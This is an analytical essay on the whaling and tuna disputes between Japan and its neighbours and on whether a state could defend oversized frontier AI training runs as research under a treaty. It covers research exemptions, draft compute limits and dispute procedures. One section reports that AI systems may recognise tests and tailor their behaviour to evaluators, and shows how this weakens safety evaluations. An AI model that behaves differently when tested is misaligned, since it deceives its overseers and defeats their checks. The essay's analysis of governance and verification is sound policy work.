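In his *Dissenting Opinion* (2014), Judge Abraham accepted that courts could review a government's claim to be doing research, but thought Japan deserved a strong presumption in its favour. Australia was in effect accusing Japan of hiding commercial whaling behind science, he wrote, and a court needs "particularly solid evidence" for such a charge. He thought the majority had relied on "weak arguments, and sometimes mere doubts". He saw no manifest mismatch between JARPA II's aims and its methods.

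Judge Abraham was right that the majority came close to a finding about motive. The majority could reply that a poor design does not imply bad faith, since officials may sincerely believe in a number they cannot justify. But the judges also wrote that weaknesses in Japan's explanations gave weight to Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

He also objected that the majority made Japan prove its case. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, agrees that the Court can be criticised for reversing the burden of proof without explaining why. The Court could have given a good reason, since only Japan knew why its scientists had chosen those values, and Australia could hardly prove that no reason existed.

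*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) objects to judges doing the work of scientists. Owada argued that the treaty leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit, acting in good faith, and its review to the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. He also saw research as part of the treaty's system, not merely an exception to it. The whaling ban itself called for a review "based upon the best scientific advice", which required someone to collect data. This is a strong point, much like Japan's complaint in 1999 that stopping its fishing would prolong the uncertainty. But the Committee can only comment on a programme, so if judges also hold back, a determined government faces little more than criticism.

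Judge Yusuf thought that the "reasonableness" standard came from outside the treaty (Yusuf (2014), *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*). Japan had by then accepted a version of that standard, but two parties' agreement on a test does not settle what a treaty means.

Another weakness of the test is that the government under review chooses the aims. On Japan's figures, detecting a 1 per cent yearly fall within six years would require 1,617 whales, and the judges had said they would not assess the merit of the aims. A careful government could therefore write a plan to fit the catch it wants. It would find it harder to behave consistently with that plan, and Japan's failure to change anything when its boats caught half the target was some of the best evidence against it.

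### Applying the test to the tuna

Serdy argues that the tuna programme had similar flaws. His article's published version, *The Other Australia/Japan Living Marine Resources Dispute*, concludes that a similar outcome, "though not inevitable, would have been amply justified". Taking the points that the judges examined in 2014:

| Point | Whaling | Tuna fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Does it involve research? | Yes | Yes |
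| Reasons for the size of the catch | Mostly missing | Weak: 2,000 tonnes alone, or 1,800 with the others' agreement |
| Thought given to other methods | Very little | Some, including a tagging trial |
| Planned and actual catch | Far apart | Close |
| End date | None | August 2001 |
| Work with outside scientists | Little | A good deal, though no agreed design |
| Fit between design and aim | Poor for two of three species | Poor for water far from the known grounds |

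The tuna programme does better than the whaling programme JARPA II on several points. The four independent scientists supported the kind of experiment Japan was running. JARPA II had no comparable backing, and 63 participants in the whaling commission's Scientific Committee declined to take part in its review because the Committee had not yet finished reviewing its predecessor, JARPA.

Serdy's strongest argument is that the experiment's design did not fit its aim. The plan let half the boats fish where they liked and barely restricted the rest, which helps explain why so few hooks went far from the commercial grounds. He also says that Japan came to justify the experiment as a way to disprove the assumption that the unfished squares were empty. Dropping that assumption would make the forecast more hopeful no matter how few fish the boats found. Suppose scientists give equal weight to three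 assumptions that put the chance of recovery at 20, 40 and 60 per cent, an average of 40. If they drop the lowest because one boat caught one fish, the average rises to 50, although the squares might still be almost empty. Serdy compares this to proving that a grey paint is not pure white and concluding that it must be blacker than everyone thought.

The criticism applies more to that justification than to the data, because the boats also recorded how many fish they caught. But Polacheck found that the 1998 results gave very different densities depending on how scientists defined the fished and unfished areas.

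Japan would also have had to explain why the research needed extra fish. Serdy notes that it had once given up 40 tonnes of its own allocation for a joint research programme because it thought the work necessary. Japan was therefore already familiar with counting research fish against its quota, as the Tribunal later required, though 40 tonnes was a small sacrifice compared with 2,000.

A tuna judgment would probably not have followed the same course as the whaling judgment. Whaling was illegal unless it fell within the research exemption, so Japan lost once it failed to justify its permits. In the tuna dispute, commercial fishing was lawful and neither treaty had an exemption for research, so deciding whether the fishing was research would not have settled whether Japan was in breach.

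Australia and New Zealand would instead have relied partly on article 119 of UNCLOS, which requires states to base conservation measures on the "best scientific evidence available". A tribunal applying it might have had to choose between Polacheck's statistics and Butterworth's, whereas the judges in the whaling case could avoid deciding whether Japan had chosen the best possible method. Serdy replies that "anyone capable of logical reasoning" could have spotted the flaws. Article 119 may also not suit an experiment, which is meant to gather evidence not yet available. Australia and New Zealand could have answered that the measure in question was Japan's decision to exceed the old limit, which the available evidence, including the agreed depletion of the stock, did not support.

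The whaling judgment helps less with Australia and New Zealand's other claim, that Japan had failed to cooperate. They would have had to show that Japan alone was responsible for the deadlock in the tuna commission. But the judges in 2014 did expect Japan to give due regard to guidelines that the whaling commission had adopted by consensus. Japan had joined in adopting the 1996 criteria for experimental fishing, which required a joint design, so a tribunal could have held Japan to them in a similar way.

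Serdy recalls that Australia's legal team gave no concerted thought to the merits before the hearing on jurisdiction. His argument is therefore one Australia might have made, and Japan never had the chance to answer it. On balance, he seems right that Japan could well have lost, though more probably for exceeding its last quota without consent than for doing poor research.

### What Japan did next

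Japan said it would comply with the judgment, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). The ruling covered only JARPA II. It did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the treaty's requirements (Payne, *Australia v. Japan*, 2014). Australia had also asked for an order against any whaling permit that was not for research, but the judges thought this unnecessary because the treaty already forbade such permits. They expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when it considered new permits.

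Japan then planned a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A. On 6 October 2015 it told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) reports that such disputes would go instead to the UNCLOS procedures, under which the tuna case had failed. A country challenging NEWREP-A would therefore have had to allege a breach of UNCLOS, as Australia and New Zealand did in 1999, and could in principle have asked the Tribunal in Hamburg for interim measures.

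In 2016, Serdy suggested that Japan would probably stay in the tuna commission even if the other members could outvote it. He observed that Japan had no history of leaving bodies whose policies it disliked, and gave whaling as the example. In December 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the whaling commission. It left on 30 June 2019, after which it no longer needed to classify its whaling as research. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the day after it left.

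### A halt before judgment

The whaling case took almost four years, and Japan kept killing whales in the meantime. The Tribunal in Hamburg issued its tuna order in four weeks, partly because it could limit the catch without examining the design of the experiment.

The judges in the 2014 case had to decide whether Japan's whaling was for scientific research because its legality under the treaty depended on the answer. They did so without defining research. They needed Japan's research plan, sample-size calculations, catch records and several days of expert evidence, little of which a court could test properly in a month. This evidence allowed them to give a final answer, which an interim order cannot do.

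An interim order like the Tribunal's also depends on a lawful catch from which the research catch can be deducted. The limit for commercial whaling was zero, so applying the same rule to JARPA II would have stopped all its killing, including any the science needed. An interim order against JARPA II would therefore have been harder to justify without some assessment of the research's value.

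## Could a state defend frontier AI training as research, and could a tribunal halt it?

Companies build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, in training runs. During a run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on huge amounts of data. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and they discover much of what it can do only after training.

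If several states agreed to limit frontier training runs, and one of them started a larger run and was told by the others to stop, its government could reuse much of Japan's case from 1999. It could argue that the run was research, that experts disagreed about whether models of this size were dangerous, and that work on smaller models would never settle the question. On that argument, a halt would prolong the uncertainty that the other states cited to justify it.

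People who want to ban such runs accept part of this argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The drafters would have preferred to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead.

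Japan argued that scientific uncertainty justified experimental fishing, but advocates of a limit on AI training draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. They argue that because nobody knows which run will produce a dangerous model, governments should set the limit well below the point where one might. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones. The tuna case has no counterpart to this problem. Japan's boats caught fish and brought back data, but a training run meant to find out whether a model is dangerous will have produced the dangerous model if the answer is yes.

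The drafters cite nuclear, naval and arms-reduction treaties, not the tuna order, as precedents for their articles on training and research. The parallel with the tuna order is therefore an inference, as are the hypothetical case below and the conclusions drawn from it.

### What European law exempts

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development on a model before it is put into service or on the market.

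Article 2(8) matters more for a large training run because it applies regardless of the run's purpose. *Recital 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the part of the preamble that explains both exemptions, extends it to "product-oriented" research. A company can therefore train a model it intends to sell without claiming that the run is scientific research.

Article 2(6) is stricter about motives than the judges in the whaling case, who accepted mixed motives if the research alone justified the programme. A model that also had a commercial purpose would fail the "sole purpose" rule, however good the research was.

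Drawing the line at release has odd results. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may bring themselves under the Act when they publish models alongside their papers, as they routinely do on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The Act may therefore apply to a university team that shares a small model, while a company can do most of the work on a far larger one in private.

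This is reasonable in a law about products, whose dangers mostly reach people on release, but less so if the danger can arise while a company is training a model or using it in-house. The preamble covers part of that gap. According to the closing lines of the recital (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), AI used for research stays under the Act unless it was built solely for research. A company that uses its commercial model to write research code could not claim the model is exempt on that ground, though it is debatable when in-house use amounts to putting a model into service.

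The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, similarly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Neither the Act nor the convention limits how large a model anyone may train.

### What the draft treaties exempt

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have stopped it.

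Under article II, the parties must presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. A state could not defend itself by saying it was only doing research, and nobody would need expert evidence about its motives like the evidence the judges heard about Japan's whaling.

Under the research exemption in article IV, the treaty's technical body may authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. These activities can exceed the ban's limit under supervision, but the United States or China can veto them. *Article IV* of a similar draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council instead.

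Under the whaling treaty, a government issued research permits to its own nationals. Under these drafts, it would have to get a permit from other states, as Japan would have had to do under the 1996 tuna criteria. That closes the most obvious loophole, but the MIRI draft leaves a smaller one because it does not define "safety evaluation". The phrase usually means testing a model that already exists, but a government could argue that it has to train a model before it can evaluate it.

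Article VIII also restricts research, including work on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, is not restricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but accept them because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on computation. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

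### Ten units and a four-unit run

Under a hypothetical treaty, each state may use 10 units of training compute a year. One state uses all 10, then starts a 4-unit run that it calls safety research. It wants to learn whether models of that size deceive their testers.

A tribunal could begin by asking whether the other states had agreed to the training run, or to criteria that the run meets. If the treaty requires their consent, as the tuna criteria did, the research defence would fail without it. A treaty that listed scientific conditions without naming anyone to apply them would be harder to enforce, because the state would assess its own run, as Japan did.

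The tribunal could also ask whether the state was willing to count the run against its 10 units, as the 1999 order required for tuna. The state has already used this year's 10, so it would have to give up 4 of next year's. The judges similarly let Japan spread its deduction over two years. The state's answer would be a good test of how much the research is worth to the government, and the tribunal would not need to judge the science.

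Under the 2014 reasonableness test, judges would examine the design more closely. They would ask why the run needs 4 units if a 1-unit model might show the same behaviour, and whether anyone had considered testing an existing model instead. They could also ask what result would make the state stop. By analogy with the sale of whale meat, selling access to the model afterwards would not disqualify the run, but the state could not make the run bigger to get a better product to sell.

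The design has a further weakness that Japan's experimental fishing did not, because AI systems, unlike tuna, may recognise that they are in an experiment. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested". According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he added that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants to see.

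Suppose a training run has a 20 per cent chance of producing a dangerous model, and that a safe model passes the tests 95 per cent of the time.

| How often a dangerous model passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because the tests usually catch it | 3% | 82% |
| 80%, because it usually recognises the tests | 17% | 50% |

If a dangerous model usually recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 20 to 17 per cent. The run could still be worth doing, because a failure would be alarming. But a state that planned to raise its limits after a pass would be relying on the less informative result. Japan's early proposals for acting on its results were similarly one-sided.

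### Why counting the run may not limit the danger

Counting research fish against a quota works because a tonne of tuna is much the same loss to the stock whoever catches it and why. Judge Treves's argument about cumulative harm also depended on this. The danger from an AI model may depend instead on the size of one run, or on the method. Suppose, in the same invented treaty, that models become dangerous above 3 units:

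| Plan for the year | Total | Largest run | Allowed under a 10-unit quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs of 2 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Five runs of 2, plus a research run of 4 | 14 | 4 | No |
| Three runs of 2 and a research run of 4 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| One run of 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

The quota stops the research run in the second row but allows the same run in the third, although both runs produce the same dangerous model. The state in the last row legally produces a far more dangerous one. The rule worked well for the tuna judges, but here it would leave out how dangerous the model is, which matters most.

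Treaty drafters have mostly chosen a limit on each run instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, bans AI systems above a set amount of computation and does not give each country a total. The MIRI draft does the same and adds a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model, to prevent anyone from building up an old model far beyond its original abilities. Its definitions do not make clear whether several rounds of further training on one model count together. If they do not, a state could exceed the limit by splitting the training into rounds.

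A limit on each run also becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 3-unit run would produce a model next year that takes 9 units today, and one the year after that takes 27, so the same limit would allow more dangerous models each year. Better fishing gear also raised catch rates, but far more slowly.

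Total computation still matters to some extent. Researchers find better methods partly by running many experiments, so a state with less computation would presumably improve its methods more slowly. A treaty could sensibly limit both the largest run and the total, and count research runs against both limits. The state in the hypothetical case would then need the other states' permission for its 4-unit run even if it had 4 units left under the total limit.

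### What the tuna order relied on

The judges in Hamburg could act in four weeks because they relied on several things that already existed. In late 2026, few of these exist for AI.

| What the judges had | Tuna, 1999 | AI training, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty binding every party | UNCLOS | None that limits training |
| A court that needed no fresh consent | ITLOS | None |
| A last agreed number | 11,750 tonnes, divided three ways | None, only proposals |
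| An undisputed baseline of harm | A severely depleted stock | Wide concern, no agreement on the risk |
| An activity they could count | Tonnes of fish | Computation, if inspectors can see the chips |

The closest thing to a common rule is the accord that the White House reached with leading American companies on 29 September 2026. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the United States with self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the accord's standards as voluntary.

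Under the accord, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could be useful to a future treaty because they would already be checking what the companies do. But the accord is between one government and companies in its own country, so no other state has promised anything under it or could complain to a court if a company broke it.

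International bodies have mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can make binding decisions. In September 2026 world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and asked for practical measures.

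Governments have moved further on weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers asked for talks on a binding agreement. In November, a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules but did not decide whether they would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported. Even if binding, the rules would cover the use of weapons, not the training of models.

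States have no last agreed limit on AI training for a tribunal to apply. A tribunal could choose another baseline, as the International Court of Justice did in 1972 when it based interim fishing limits on recent catches. For AI, it might hold each state to the size of its largest training run so far. It would first have to know how large those runs were, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some models because companies do not publish the data.

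OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit in a post on 30 November 2026. It called on the leading companies to agree how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each new threshold (Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead, a burden the tuna judges never explicitly placed on Japan. But the proposal sets no figure that a court could apply, and proving that the safeguards work might itself require a research run close to the threshold.

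AI comes closest to the conditions of 1999 in its use of computation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Finding one with fewer than about 100 may be quite difficult.

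Their draft would therefore require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only slowly. Without such checks, violations can stay hidden, as the tuna catches did.

### Which court could hear the case?

No court has the kind of power over AI training that UNCLOS gave ITLOS over tuna fishing. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, as Australia and Japan had before the whaling case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. Either country could agree to a single case, but a government that wanted to finish its training run would have no reason to.

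Other routes exist in theory. A dispute might fall under an existing treaty that sends cases to the court, but it would then have to be about that treaty and not about AI risk as such. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on states' duties, but the opinion would not be binding. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each have a veto. The Council of Europe's convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, much like the article of the 1993 Convention that ended the tuna arbitration.

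Even the MIRI draft would not create a court. Under article XI, a state suspected of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The dispute then goes to an executive council that acts by consensus and whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could presumably block a finding against itself, just as any member could block a quota in the tuna commission.

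The MIRI draft avoids the tuna commission's worst problem, which was that a deadlock could leave no limit in force. If the council cannot agree on new thresholds, the old ones stay in force. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ cannot start unless both countries' inspectors approve it, so a deadlock stops the training. The director of the technical body can also tighten a threshold immediately for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk, and the body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. These powers are the closest the draft comes to provisional measures.

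If a state ignores them, the others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort under article XII, sabotage its AI projects or attack its data centres. Given that last resort, it seems a mistake to leave out a court that could order a temporary halt within days. Scher and colleagues modelled their disputes article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which at least lets its members take a case to the International Court of Justice if they agree to.

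### Is there an agreed danger?

The tuna judges did not need to decide whose forecast was right because Japan accepted that the stock was severely depleted. A tribunal asked to halt a training run would look for a similar admission. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scher and colleagues also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

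Lawyers could use such remarks much as Crawford used the reports that Japanese scientists had signed. The remarks would be weaker evidence because they come from researchers and company heads, not governments, and concern something that might happen. The tuna scientists had described a fall in the stock that had already happened.

Christiano opened his lectures by saying that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells (2026), *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and nobody can stop them. He put the chance of this in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and hosts the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than people expected and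 that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports both speakers).

Christiano had just joined the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. He was speaking for himself, but a board member's warning against the company's interests deserves some weight, for the same reason that the Japanese scientists' signatures did. He also proposed a pause that a tribunal could in principle order. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argued that the leading companies should stop working on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the most advanced system, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if their models were getting out of control. A limit on the size of training runs would not stop this work, since a company can improve its algorithms without a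 record-breaking run.

Others have put the danger lower or further off. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from the leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues cite the survey as evidence of alarm, because 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent gave a lower figure, and the respondents' combined forecast did not reach an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task until 2047.

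The survey is three years old, and AI has improved very quickly since, so its predicted dates are now less reliable. Its figures also do not show that most respondents thought the risk negligible, because a 5 per cent chance of extinction is not negligible. Still, a tribunal would face expert opinion at least as divided as in the Hamburg case, and it would have no agreed fact to rely on.

A tribunal could compare the consequences of wrongly halting a run with those of wrongly allowing it. If extinction is at stake, even a small probability seems to justify a halt, and Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance unacceptable. But this reasoning would stop almost any run. Also, if a 10 per cent risk over a year came equally from fifty runs, each would account for only about 0.2 per cent. Every government would then say that its own run was not the problem, as Japan did about its 2,000 tonnes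 of experimental catch.

Judge Shearer's approach would avoid most of this, because a tribunal would only have to decide whether a state had exceeded an agreed limit without the others' consent. Applying it to AI would require a limit that states had already accepted, so a treaty that set a numerical limit would help a tribunal more than further argument about probabilities.

### A lost experiment or a loophole

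A halt might stop research that the world needs. In the interview, Christiano did not give any current method a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Researchers may be able to test some new methods only on more capable models than they have now. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on advanced AI to solve the problem, because they think an AI capable enough to help may already be too dangerous to trust.

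An interim halt would probably set AI researchers back less than it did Japan's scientists, because engineers can save a half-trained model and resume training later, while a fleet that misses its season has to wait a year. The chips would stand idle or do other work, and rivals might catch up. These losses seem acceptable for a halt of a few weeks, provided that the rivals are under the same order. But a ban lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, could lose very large benefits, including new medicines.

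The harm from a loophole would grow with every state that used it. Almost any training run can also count as safety research, because the developer will test the model afterwards. If the label were enough, a limit would bind only the governments honest enough not to misuse it. In the invented treaty, five states that each added a 4-unit "research" run would produce five models above the danger line in a year. Japan's whaling permits began as soon as the ban did, which gives some idea of how fast this can happen.

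Most safety research should not need an exemption, since people can do it on existing models or in training runs below the limit. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition before "another warning shot", and a ban on superintelligence would not affect this research. The difficult cases are questions that researchers could answer only with a model above the limit. Nobody can be sure how many of these there are, and the people best placed to judge often work for companies that want to train such models.

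For those cases, the tuna commission's 2001 settlement is a better guide than the 1999 order. It left the research design to outside scientists and the size of the catch to governments. An AI treaty could divide the work in a similar way. Independent scientists would work out the smallest training run that could answer the question, who would monitor it, and what each result would mean for the limit. Governments would then decide whether anyone should run it, and any state with a veto could still refuse.
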